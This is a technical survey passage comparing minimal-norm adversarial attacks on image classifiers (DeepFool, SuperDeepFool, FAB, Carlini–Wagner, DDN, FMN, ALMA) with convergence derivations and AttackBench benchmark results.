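Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues define a family of attacks, SDF($m$, $n$), that alternates $m$ DeepFool steps with $n$ projections. The version above is SDF($\infty$, 1), where $\infty$ means that DeepFool runs until it changes the label. In the table comparing the versions, the lengths and gradient counts come from a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and the cosines come from three other CIFAR-10 networks.

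| Attack | Median length | Gradient computations | Cosine, LeNet | Cosine, ResNet-18 | Cosine, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.15 | 14 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| SDF(1, 1) | 0.13 | 22 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| SDF(1, 3) | 0.14 | 26 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| SDF(3, 1) | 0.11 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| SDF($\infty$, 1) | 0.10 | 32 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

SDF($\infty$, 1) shortened the median perturbation by a third and needed a little over twice as many gradients. SDF(1, 3), which uses extra projections, needed more gradients than SDF(1, 1) and found longer perturbations. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues speculate that repeated projections undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary. This fits their analysis, which shows that repeating the projection on its own either aligns the perturbation with the gradient or shrinks it to zero.

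On ResNet-18, the best version's perturbations have a cosine of only 0.72 with the normal to the decision boundary, an angle of about 44 degrees. They are much closer to perpendicular to the boundary than DeepFool's, but the test does not support calling them minimal.

The difference in length was larger on most of the bigger or more robust networks. Each cell below gives the median length and the number of gradient computations.

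| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.26; 14 | 0.09; 25 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B-16), CIFAR-10 | 0.29; 19 | 0.10; 32 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31; 23 | 0.09; 37 |
| ResNet-50 trained on adversarial perturbations, ImageNet | 1.36; 34 | 0.80; 49 |
| Network trained for certified robustness, MNIST | 5.31; 43 | 1.37; 52 |

On the MNIST network, DeepFool also failed to change the label of 6.6% of the images, while SuperDeepFool succeeded on every image. All these architectures date from 2021 or earlier.

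DeepFool's perturbations are too long by a factor that varies between networks, so they may not rank networks correctly by robustness. In the earlier experiment with pooling layers, adding max-pooling raised SuperDeepFool's median perturbation length by about 30%, but raised DeepFool's from 0.40 to 0.90. Someone who used only DeepFool would conclude that pooling more than doubled the network's robustness.

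### The projection on the ellipse

In the earlier example, DeepFool started from $(2.2, 0.6)$, outside the ellipse $x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 = 4$, and reached the boundary at about $(1.906, 0.302)$. Its perturbation had length 0.418, compared with the minimum of 0.411. The gradient there is about $(3.813, 2.418)$. Projecting the total perturbation onto this gradient gives the point $(1.856, 0.382)$, which is 0.407 from the start and still just outside the ellipse. DeepFool then returns to the boundary at $(1.852, 0.378)$, where the perturbation has length 0.413. A second round ends at $(1.881, 0.340)$ with length 0.412, and the length approaches 0.411 with further rounds.

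These figures leave out the overshoot. A tangent to an ellipse lies outside it except at the point of contact, so without overshoot the projected points would never change the label and the loop would never end. With DeepFool's usual 2% overshoot, the first projected point falls just inside the ellipse. The loop stops there, having shortened the perturbation from 0.426 to 0.415.

When the starting point is inside the ellipse, the loop stops after one round. DeepFool's single step from $(1, 0.5)$ overshoots the boundary and lands at $(1.2, 0.9)$, a perturbation of length 0.447. The projection moves this point to $(1.14, 0.92)$, which reduces the length to 0.443. The label has already changed, so SuperDeepFool stops, although the boundary is only 0.350 from the starting point. The final line search then shortens the perturbation along the corrected direction to 0.350, which matches the minimum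 to three decimal places. Along DeepFool's original direction, a line search gives 0.353.

### When the projection converges

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove separate local results for the DeepFool step and the projection, but acknowledge that they have no guarantee for the algorithm that combines them. A short calculation, not taken from their paper or the others discussed here, gives a condition for the combination to converge near the optimum.

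Let $x_*$ be the nearest boundary point and $d$ its distance from the image. In two dimensions, put $x_*$ at the origin and the image directly above it at height $d$. Close to $x_*$, the boundary has height $-\kappa t^2/2$ at horizontal distance $t$, where $\kappa$ is its curvature. If $\kappa$ is positive, the boundary bends away from the image, as the ellipse does when the image is outside it.

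Suppose that DeepFool has reached the boundary at a small sideways distance $t$ from $x_*$. The boundary's slope there is $-\kappa t$, so its perpendicular leans sideways by $\kappa t$ for each unit of height. The projection starts at the image and moves a distance of about $d$ down this perpendicular, so it lands at a sideways distance of about $-\kappa d t$. The landing point is off the boundary by an amount of order $t^2$, so DeepFool's return to the boundary barely changes the sideways distance. One full round therefore gives

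$$t_{\text{new}} \approx -\kappa d\, t.$$

The error shrinks only if $|\kappa| d < 1$, meaning that the image's distance to the boundary is less than the boundary's radius of curvature. In the ellipse example, $\kappa$ is about 1.24 at the nearest point and $d$ is 0.411, so each round should roughly halve the error and reverse its sign. The perturbation's direction follows this pattern, differing from the optimal direction by 8.4 degrees after DeepFool, 4.5 degrees on the other side after one round, and 2.2 degrees on the original side after two.

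If the boundary bends towards the image, the condition holds almost automatically, because with $|\kappa| d$ greater than 1, nearby boundary points would be closer to the image than $x_*$. If the boundary bends away, $|\kappa| d$ can be arbitrarily large. From $(3, 0.3)$, the distance to the same ellipse is 1.030 and $\kappa d$ is nearly 2. DeepFool's perturbation has length 1.045, and the next two rounds lengthen it to 1.072 and 1.091. Keeping the shortest perturbation found would prevent this increase, but the published algorithm returns the last one.

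In an image space with thousands of dimensions, the boundary has a separate curvature in each principal direction, and the condition applies to each. In a flat direction, one projection removes the error. Mickisch and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the boundary near natural images was flat in most directions and curved in only a few. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues likewise justify their algorithm, SuperDeepFool, by the boundary's small average curvature. *GeoDA* (2020), a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label, relies on the same property. It estimates the boundary's perpendicular from repeated queries, and the paper claims a proof that the L2 version converges to the minimal perturbation. Even when average curvature is low, though, SuperDeepFool's errors can grow in a single sharply curved direction.

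### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

An earlier attack also used the original image to correct DeepFool, but in small amounts over many iterations. Croce and Hein (2019) introduced it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, arguing that DeepFool finds the boundary quickly but "has no incentive to provide a solution close to" the original image.

At the current point $x_i$, their attack linearises the boundary with the nearest rival class, as DeepFool does. It then finds two points on the resulting plane: $p_i$, the point nearest to $x_i$, and $p_0$, the point nearest to the original image $x_0$. The next point is a mixture of the two:

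$$x_{i+1} = (1 - \alpha)\, p_i + \alpha\, p_0, \qquad \alpha = \min\left\{\frac{\|p_i - x_i\|_2}{\|p_i - x_i\|_2 + \|p_0 - x_0\|_2},\ \alpha_{\max}\right\}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this would be a DeepFool step, except in how it handles pixel limits. A larger $\alpha$ draws the point towards the perturbation that would be shortest if the linearisation were exact. Croce and Hein keep $\alpha$ small because the linearisation is most reliable near $x_i$, and $x_0$ may be far away. They set $\alpha_{\max}$ to 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and to 0.05 on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. To help cross the boundary, the attack also extends both moves by 5% on the two smaller datasets and by 30% on Restricted ImageNet, then clips the result.

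The attack also finds the nearest point on the plane among valid images, instead of projecting onto the plane and then clipping to the pixel limits. Consider a linear classifier with two pixel values, where the label changes once their sum falls to 0.2. Starting from $(0.1, 0.5)$, the unconstrained projection subtracts 0.2 from each value and gives $(-0.1, 0.3)$. Clipping turns this into $(0, 0.3)$, which has a sum of 0.3 and so keeps the original label. Each further step with clipping halves the remaining gap. The constrained projection reaches $(0, 0.2)$ in one step. Computing it takes about as long as sorting the pixel values, which is much faster than running the network. If no valid image lies on the plane, the attack moves to the corner of the allowed range closest to the plane.

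When the label changes, DeepFool stops. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack records the perturbation if it is the shortest so far and then moves the current point a tenth of the way back towards the original image:

$$x_{i+1} \leftarrow 0.1\, x_0 + 0.9\, x_{i+1}.$$

The attack continues from there, so it can follow the boundary to a closer point. After a fixed number of iterations, it runs a final search that interpolates three times between the best adversarial image and the original. It can also restart from random points whose distance from the original is half the length of the best perturbation found so far.

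If $x_i$ is exactly on the boundary, $p_0$ is the point that SuperDeepFool's projection would give, ignoring the pixel limits. The attacks differ mainly in how far they move towards it. Suppose the boundary is flat nearby and the current perturbation meets it at a sideways distance $t$ from the nearest point. SuperDeepFool removes this error in one projection. In the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, the backward step reduces it to $0.9t$. The image is then about ten times as far from the plane as the current point, so $\alpha$ is about 0.09 and the next mixture reduces the error to about $0.82t$. A tenfold reduction takes about a dozen iterations. But the smaller corrections should make the attack less prone to the growing swings that SuperDeepFool shows from $(3, 0.3)$.

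Croce and Hein tested their additions one at a time on an MNIST network, using the L-infinity norm. The bias towards the original image improved on DeepFool even without the backward step, and the full attack did best. For the L2 norm, DeepFool left an average of 56.1% of images correctly classified across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and five maximum perturbation lengths, while the new attack with ten restarts left 36.4%. On Restricted ImageNet, the figures were 45.7% and 33.2%.

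These gains require more computation, because each iteration runs the network forwards twice and backwards once, and the attack continues after its first success. Croce and Hein propose a version that avoids computing a gradient for every class on datasets such as ImageNet. It fixes one rival class per restart, starting with the second most likely, and counts any wrong label as a success.

### Bounds on the distance to the boundary

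Neither SuperDeepFool nor the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack provides a bound on how far its result is from the minimum. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, derived such a bound for a simpler procedure. It computes the gradient once, at the original image, and follows a straight line in that direction to the first point where the label changes. Let $t(x)$ be the length of this line and $d(x)$ the true distance to the boundary. Then $d(x) \le t(x)$, because the line ends on the boundary. Brau and colleagues prove that, for images close enough to the boundary,

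$$\frac{t(x)}{\rho} \le d(x) \le t(x),$$

where $\rho$ is a constant between $\sqrt{2}$ and 2.

The proof limits both the error in the line's direction and the bending of the boundary. Let $p$ be the nearest boundary point and $d$ its distance. Suppose the gradient at the image differs by less than an angle $\alpha$ from the perpendicular at $p$. Suppose also that, within a distance $d$ of $p$, the boundary stays inside a flat slab that extends $\beta d$ to either side of the tangent plane. Measured perpendicular to that plane, the line has to travel at most $d + \beta d$ before it leaves the slab on the far side, where the label has changed. The line may be slanted by up to $\alpha$, so its length is at most

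$$\frac{(1 + \beta)\, d}{\cos\alpha} = 2d\cos\alpha \quad \text{if } \beta = \cos 2\alpha.$$

For $\alpha$ between 0 and 45 degrees, the factor $2\cos\alpha$ lies between $\sqrt{2}$ and 2, so this argument can at best locate the minimum to within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

The theorem assumes that the function $f$, whose sign decides the label, is infinitely differentiable, has a nonzero gradient on the boundary, and is positive everywhere outside some ball, which keeps the boundary bounded. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions do not hold in general. They argue that one can replace $f$ with a function that agrees with it on the images of interest and stays positive far away, and can regard the network as a rounded version of a smooth function. The second argument is weaker for ReLU networks because a smooth function that closely follows a sharp corner has very large second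 derivatives there, which shrink the region where the bound holds.

The size of that region depends on the ratio $G/H$, where $G$ is the smallest length of the gradient near the boundary and $H$ is the largest norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the gradient changes. Brau and colleagues choose $\rho \approx 1.461$ to make their guaranteed region large, and the bound then holds for images within about $0.135\,G/H$ of the boundary.

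The same ratio governs the other two methods. The boundary's curvature is at most $H/G$, so SuperDeepFool's rounds converge near the optimum whenever $d < G/H$, provided that $G$ and $H$ cover the region concerned. For DeepFool, the proof by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues implies that if one step has length $s$, the next has length at most $(H/2G)\,s^2$. The steps therefore shrink if the first is shorter than $2G/H$. (Their formal statement instead requires the distance to be less than $(G/H)^2$, which compares a length with a squared length and does not match the proof.)

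The measured ratio appears too large for either guarantee to cover a typical image. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that the Hessian norm divided by the gradient length averaged about 74. If this is a rough value for $H/G$, Brau and colleagues' guarantee covers only images within about 0.002 of the boundary, while the median distance that SuperDeepFool found on such a network was 0.09. SuperDeepFool's convergence is guaranteed when the ratio times the distance is below 1, but 74 times 0.09 is about 6.7. The attack may still converge, because the Hessian norm reflects the most sharply curved direction and the boundary itself may be flatter.

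The bound also does not apply directly to DeepFool's output, because DeepFool recomputes the gradient and leaves the straight line. Where the bound holds, it is still useful for judging an attack, because the minimum must lie between $t(x)/\rho$ and the length of the shortest perturbation any attack has found.

Brau and colleagues could not compute the theoretical region for their networks, so they estimated it from data, using four small networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Their reference distance came from a slow penalty attack, which runs up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each of 12 penalty values and gives only an upper bound on the true minimum distance. The bound for $\rho \approx 1.461$ first failed at a reference distance of 0.59 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, where the average distances were 1.33 and 0.49. The estimated region therefore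 covered only images much closer to the boundary than average.

They then ran DeepFool and three other attacks with a maximum perturbation length of $t(x)/\rho$, which should make success impossible inside the region. No attack succeeded there on MNIST or the traffic signs, but attacks succeeded on one image each in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The region was estimated from a random 60% of the test images, so these successes don't contradict the theorem, but a region estimated this way cannot be used to certify that a particular image is safe.

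Brau and colleagues tried finding the crossing point with both Newton's method and bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval. Newton's method can miss the first crossing and land on a later one. On CIFAR-10, the estimated region shrank from 0.13 with bisection to 0.01 with Newton's method.

Averaged over all images, the straight line was 1.2 to 2.2 times as long as the reference distance. DeepFool was closer on every dataset except MNIST, but its perturbations were still 20% to 47% longer than those of the penalty method.

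## Other searches for the minimum and how the attacks compare

DeepFool and its successors calculate where the decision boundary would lie if the classifier were linear. Four other attacks use general optimisation methods, taking many small gradient steps. They differ mainly in how they balance changing the label against keeping the perturbation short.

The margin $g(r)$ is the gap between the logit of the original class $k_0$ and the highest of the other logits:

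$$g(r) = f_{k_0}(x + r) - \max_{k \neq k_0} f_k(x + r).$$

It is positive while the label holds, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it.

### Carlini–Wagner: a penalty on the margin

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner presented their attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In its untargeted form, it minimises

$$\|r\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big(g(r),\, 0\big), \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big) - x,$$

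by gradient descent on $w$, a list with one number per pixel value. The first term penalises length and the second penalises keeping the original label. The weight $c$ sets the balance between them. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel value of $x + r$ stays between 0 and 1 whatever $w$ is.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the second term on MNIST. With randomly chosen target classes, the margin between logits gave perturbations with an average length of 3.47. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, gave 4.35, and a margin between probabilities succeeded on only 44% of attempts. They found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the line from the image to the adversarial example, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. A loss built on that probability needs a huge weight to get the search moving,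 about a million on average for one of the versions. Once the probability starts to rise, the same weight drowns out the length term. (They give the same explanation for cross-entropy. It fits the untargeted case, but in a targeted attack the logarithm in the loss removes most of the flattening at the start.)

The tanh formula affects the result less. Clipping the pixel values after each step gave an average length of 3.41, slightly shorter than the 3.47 with tanh. The advantage of tanh is that it works with any standard optimiser, including Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable and was the fastest of the three tested. Tanh also slows changes to very dark and very bright pixels, because a pixel value $v$ changes with $w$ at a rate of $2v(1-v)$. At $v = 0.01$ this rate is about 25 times lower than at mid-grey, although Adam's separate step sizes partly compensate.

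The hardest part is choosing $c$. Suppose the margin falls linearly from $m$ at a rate of $s$ per unit of distance. At distance $t$ the objective is $t^2 + c(m - st)$, which is lowest at $t = cs/2$. The search therefore reaches the boundary, at $t = m/s$, only if

$$c \geq \frac{2m}{s^2}.$$

With $m = 1$ and $s = 2$, the boundary is 0.5 away and the threshold for $c$ is 0.5. At $c = 0.4$, the search settles at a distance of 0.4, short of the boundary, so the label does not change. The threshold depends on the image's margin and gradient, so no single weight suits every image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) found that the best weight on MNIST ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000. Attacks on networks trained on adversarial perturbations often needed larger weights. This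 follows from the formula if those networks' boundaries are further away and their margins fall more slowly.

In the linear example, any weight above the threshold also gives the exact minimum. On a real network, too large a weight makes gradient descent cross the boundary by the route that lowers the margin fastest. In Carlini and Wagner's test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with the weight $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but above 1 the perturbations grew longer. They therefore search for the smallest weight that works. In 70% of cases, the perturbation found with that weight was within 5% of the best one found with any weight, and in 98% it was within 30%.

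The pseudo-code in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) runs a complete minimisation for each weight, then adjusts the weight based on whether the attack succeeded, and keeps the shortest successful perturbation. It also shrinks the rescaled pixel values slightly before converting them to $w$, because $w$ would otherwise be infinite for pure black and pure white.

This search takes a lot of computation. In their comparison, Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 gradient steps for each of 20 weights, or 200,000 steps per image, though they report that 1,000 steps per weight usually came within 5% of the optimum.

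Their experiments also dealt with rounding, which the DeepFool experiments of 2015 did not. They rounded each result to whole grey levels and, where this undid the attack, changed one pixel value at a time until the label changed again. This always restored the attack. In an extreme case on ImageNet, they fooled the Inception v3 network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, a change of at most one grey level.

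### Decoupled Direction and Norm: a sphere that shrinks and grows

Rony and colleagues removed the penalty weight. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), sets the perturbation's length separately from its direction. Let $u$ be the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current point, scaled to length 1. Each iteration takes a step of size $\alpha$ along $u$ and then rescales the perturbation to a chosen length $\varepsilon_k$:

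$$r_k = \varepsilon_k\,\frac{r_{k-1} + \alpha u}{\|r_{k-1} + \alpha u\|_2}, \qquad \varepsilon_k = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{if } r_{k-1} \text{ changes the label,} \\ (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

Each iteration leaves the perturbation on a sphere around the original image. The sphere shrinks after a success and grows after a failure. The attack clips the pixel values after each iteration and finally returns the shortest perturbation that changed the label. It scales the gradient to length 1 because cross-entropy can grow by several orders of magnitude during the search, which would otherwise make the steps very uneven.

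When the sphere touches the decision boundary, the gradient and the perturbation point the same way. Further steps then don't change the perturbation's direction, but they change its length, which moves the image back and forth across the boundary. One success and one failure multiply the length by $(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma) = 1 - \gamma^2$, so the attack tries slightly different lengths near the boundary. With $\gamma = 0.05$, each such pair of steps shortens the perturbation by 0.25%.

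The calculation used earlier for SuperDeepFool also shows how DDN corrects its direction, although it does not appear in the paper by Rony and colleagues. Let $t$ again be the sideways error, $d$ the distance to the boundary and $\kappa$ its curvature. One step along the gradient, followed by rescaling, gives

$$t_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{(1 - \kappa\alpha)\,d}{d + \alpha}\; t.$$

SuperDeepFool's error grows whenever the boundary bends away so sharply that $\kappa d$ exceeds 1. With DDN, a small enough step $\alpha$ always makes the error shrink. From the point $(3, 0.3)$ outside the ellipse, where SuperDeepFool's perturbations grew longer with each round, DDN with $\alpha = 0.1$ would reduce the error by about a quarter per step. But DDN is slower. On a flat boundary, a DDN step as long as the perturbation only halves the error, which SuperDeepFool removes in one round.

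DDN is still far faster than Carlini–Wagner. Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with DDN in less than ten minutes, compared with more than 35 hours for Carlini–Wagner, and they report better results. This speed made the attack practical for training. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to a length of 0.5, a network trained with DDN classified 67.6% of images correctly under attack, while one trained with projected gradient descent classified 56.1% correctly.

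### Fast Minimum-Norm: a linear estimate of the radius

DDN starts with a perturbation of length 1, which may be far from the minimum. With $\gamma = 0.05$, shrinking it to 0.1 takes 45 successful steps in a row. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), published in 2021, extends DDN to other norms and uses a linearisation to estimate the distance to the boundary.

For a linear margin, the distance to the boundary in the $L_p$ norm is the margin divided by the gradient's length in the dual norm $L_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The L2 norm is its own dual. For the L-infinity norm the dual is L1, because changing every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Until its first success, FMN sets the radius to

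$$\varepsilon_k = \|r_{k-1}\|_p + \frac{g(r_{k-1})}{\|\nabla g(r_{k-1})\|_q}.$$

In the L2 norm, the estimate at the original image equals the length of DeepFool's first step.

After the first success, the radius changes by a factor, as in DDN. It grows to $(1 + \gamma_k)\,\varepsilon_{k-1}$ after a failure. After a success it shrinks to $(1 - \gamma_k)\,\varepsilon_{k-1}$ or to the length of the best perturbation so far, whichever is smaller. The perturbation itself follows

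$$r_k = \Pi_{\varepsilon_k}\!\left(r_{k-1} - \alpha_k \frac{\nabla g(r_{k-1})}{\|\nabla g(r_{k-1})\|_2}\right),$$

where $\Pi_{\varepsilon_k}$ moves the result to the nearest point whose $L_p$ norm is at most $\varepsilon_k$. Both $\gamma_k$ and the step size $\alpha_k$ decrease during the search, so early iterations explore and later ones refine.

### ALMA: adjusting the penalty during the search

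ALMA, also from 2021, returns to a penalty but adjusts its weight during the search. Its name refers to the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for minimising one quantity while keeping another within a limit. For the L2 problem, the textbook form minimises

$$\|r\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{2\rho}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \mu + \rho\, g(r)\big)^2 - \mu^2\Big]$$

over $r$ and then updates the multiplier $\mu$:

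$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \rho\, g(r)\big).$$

The multiplier $\mu$ has the same role as Carlini–Wagner's $c$. It rises when the label has not changed, since $g(r)$ is then positive, and falls when the perturbation has gone past the boundary. The parameter $\rho$ controls how strongly $\mu$ changes in each case.

In the linear example with $m = 1$ and $s = 2$, starting from $\mu = 0$ with $\rho = 1$, the first minimisation gives a perturbation of length 0.333 and raises $\mu$ to 0.333. The next three give lengths of 0.444, 0.481 and 0.494, and $\mu$ takes the same values. Both approach 0.5, which is the distance to the boundary and also the threshold weight calculated above. ALMA thus finds the weight that Carlini–Wagner finds by repeating the whole attack. The textbook method completes a minimisation before each update of $\mu$, whereas ALMA updates $\mu$ during a single run of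 gradient steps and uses a modified penalty function.

### The comparison by SuperDeepFool's developers

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared these attacks with their own SuperDeepFool and with the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack. For attacks that use a fixed number of iterations, they tried both 100 and 1,000 and reported the better result. Each cell below gives the median L2 length and the average number of gradient computations per image.

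| Attack | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on adversarial perturbations, ImageNet | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Network trained for certified robustness, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31; 23 | 1.36; 34 | 0.26; 14 | 5.31; 43 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.21; 82,667 | 1.17; 52,000 | 0.12; 90,000 | usually fails; 90,000 |
| DDN | 0.17; 1,000 | 1.10; 1,000 | 0.13; 100 | 1.46; 1,000 |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary | 0.10; 900 | 0.81; 900 | 0.11; 100 | 3.34; 10,000 |
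| FMN | 0.10; 1,000 | 0.82; 1,000 | 0.11; 100 | 1.34; 1,000 |
| ALMA | 0.10; 100 | 0.85; 100 | 0.10; 100 | 1.26; 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09; 37 | 0.80; 49 | 0.09; 25 | 1.37; 52 |

These lengths are only upper bounds on the minimum. The gap between 0.31 and 0.09 on the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 is ample evidence that DeepFool's perturbations are longer than the minimum, but it doesn't show how far below 0.09 the true median might be.

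On the same network, four attacks had perturbation norms of 0.09 or 0.10. Because these figures are rounded to two decimals, the real difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20%. It is clearer that SuperDeepFool needs less computation, with 37 gradients compared with 100 for ALMA. This comparison is also imperfect, because SuperDeepFool stops by itself while the user decides how long ALMA runs, and ALMA may have found its best perturbation well before the last iteration.

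Carlini–Wagner needed more than 2,000 times as many gradients as SuperDeepFool on ResNet-50 and found perturbations more than twice as long. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran Carlini–Wagner with settings from the DDN paper, so tuning it better might improve its results. On the MNIST network, it changed the label of fewer than 5% of the images.

On the MNIST network, ALMA and FMN both had shorter median perturbations than SuperDeepFool, although the paper names only ALMA as doing better. ALMA's median was 1.26, 8% shorter than SuperDeepFool's 1.37, but it used about 19 times as many gradients. FMN's median was 1.34, but it failed on 11% of the images. With 100 iterations instead of 1,000, ALMA's median rose fourfold and FMN's success rate fell from 89% to 68%.

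The group also trained a WRN-28-10 on SuperDeepFool's perturbations and compared it with a network trained on DDN's. SuperDeepFool then needed perturbations with a median length of 1.01 to fool the first network and 0.73 to fool the second. With ALMA, which neither network had trained on, the medians were 1.06 and 0.71, so the first network had not just learned to resist SuperDeepFool.

### AttackBench's common budget

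New attacks tend to look best in their developers' own tests. In the 2025 version of AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions. Each could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the logits, and backward passes, which compute gradients. The benchmark wraps the network in code that counts these passes. Once an attack has used its budget, the code returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the search cannot progress further. The code also records the shortest successful perturbation, because some implementations return only the last perturbation they tried.

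The L2 tests covered 42 attack implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks and nine on four ImageNet networks. All used default settings, apart from changes to fit the budget. To include fixed-budget attacks, the benchmark runs them at up to ten perturbation lengths, first doubling or halving the length and then using a binary search.

The benchmark scores each attack against the best result that any of them found. Let $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ be the share of images that the network still classifies correctly when attack $a$ may use perturbations up to length $\varepsilon$. An imaginary best attack takes, for each image, the shortest perturbation from all the implementations. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the length at which this best attack has fooled the network on every image. With $A_a$ for the area under $\rho_a$ between 0 and $\varepsilon_0$, and $A_*$ for the same area for the best attack, the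 optimality score is

$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}.$$

(The paper prints $\rho(\varepsilon_0)$, which would be zero. *Adversarial Frontiers* gives the formula with $\rho(0)$, the accuracy on unchanged images.)

The area is an average perturbation length in disguise. If $d$ is the length that the attack needs for an image and $d_*$ the shortest length that any attack found, the score simplifies to

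$$\xi_a = \frac{\varepsilon_0 - \text{average of } \min(d, \varepsilon_0)}{\varepsilon_0 - \text{average of } d_*},$$

with averages over the images that the network classifies correctly at the start. A failure counts as $\varepsilon_0$.

This form shows that the score is not a ratio of lengths. Suppose the shortest known perturbations for three images have lengths 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and an attack finds perturbations twice as long. Capped at 0.6, its lengths are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and its score is $(0.6 - 0.4)/(0.6 - 0.3)$, or 67%. If the shortest known perturbation for the third image has length 1.2 instead of 0.6, the same attack scores 86%, though its perturbations are still twice the shortest known length. A single hard-to-attack image can therefore raise the score of an inaccurate attack.

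On CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD tied for first in the L2 ranking with an average score of 92.9%. APGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. Its targeted version followed with 92.2%, then the primal-dual attack PDGD with 91.7% and FMN with 90.8%. DDN also came first on ImageNet, ahead of targeted APGD at 98.1%.

Scores differ widely between networks, which the averages don't show. The table gives scores in percent for one implementation of each attack. The last column is the average of the other five.

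| Attack | No defence | Certified defence | Trained to resist unseen attacks | Gradient-hiding defence | Trained on adversarial and extra data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| FMN | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
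| Fast Adaptive Boundary | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |

DeepFool's best implementation was among the five lowest-ranked L2 entries. On the network with no defence, the original code stopped after about 28 of the 2,000 available passes. The benchmark ranks attacks by the best perturbation they find within the budget, so finishing early does not improve an attack's score. DeepFool is quick, but other attacks found shorter perturbations by running longer.

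The gradient-hiding defence makes gradients unreliable for locating the decision boundary. DeepFool and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which compute their moves from a linearised boundary, scored close to zero against it. DeepFool changed the label of every image, but its perturbations were so large that they added almost nothing to its score. Without this network, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack would average 94.0%, second only to DDN in the table. ALMA matched or beat every other attack on two networks and did poorly on two others. Much of the ranking therefore depends on which networks are tested.

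AttackBench did not test SuperDeepFool, so its results neither confirm nor refute those reported by SuperDeepFool's developers. The AttackBench team includes developers of DDN, FMN and ALMA, so the benchmark is not independent of those attacks. One of these developers, Jérôme Rony, also co-wrote Adversarial Library, the collection that supplied many of the best implementations. The common budget and public code limit possible bias, but other teams did not help choose the networks or the score.

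DDN ranks differently in the two comparisons. It came first on ImageNet in AttackBench, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found it well behind FMN, with a median perturbation length of 0.17 against 0.10. Rounding may explain the difference, although neither paper establishes this. Rony and colleagues mention an option that rounds the image to whole grey levels in every iteration. AttackBench lists two versions of DDN from Adversarial Library, apparently one with rounding and one without, which scored 82.4% and 98.0% on one of the networks. Changing $n$ pixel values by one grey level each produces a perturbation of length $\sqrt{n}/255$. A rounded perturbation of length 0.10 can therefore alter at most about 650 of the 150,528 values in a standard ResNet-50 input, so it cannot spread small changes over the whole picture.

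### Faulty and mismatched implementations

Cinà and colleagues found that the same attack could give very different results in different libraries. On the undefended network, FMN scored 97.5% in Adversarial Library and 66.2% in Foolbox. On ImageNet with the L2 norm, APGD scored 95.9% in Adversarial Library and 36.2% in its original code. The original code used cross-entropy, while Adversarial Library defaulted to a loss based on differences between logits.

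Some differences came from how implementations used their limited number of passes through the model. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox started APGD from five random points instead of one, which used up the passes before the search could try smaller perturbations. In the L1 norm, this reduced the score from 90.9% to about 26%. Some versions of Carlini–Wagner and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack computed the gradients of two logits separately, although one backward pass on their difference would have been enough.

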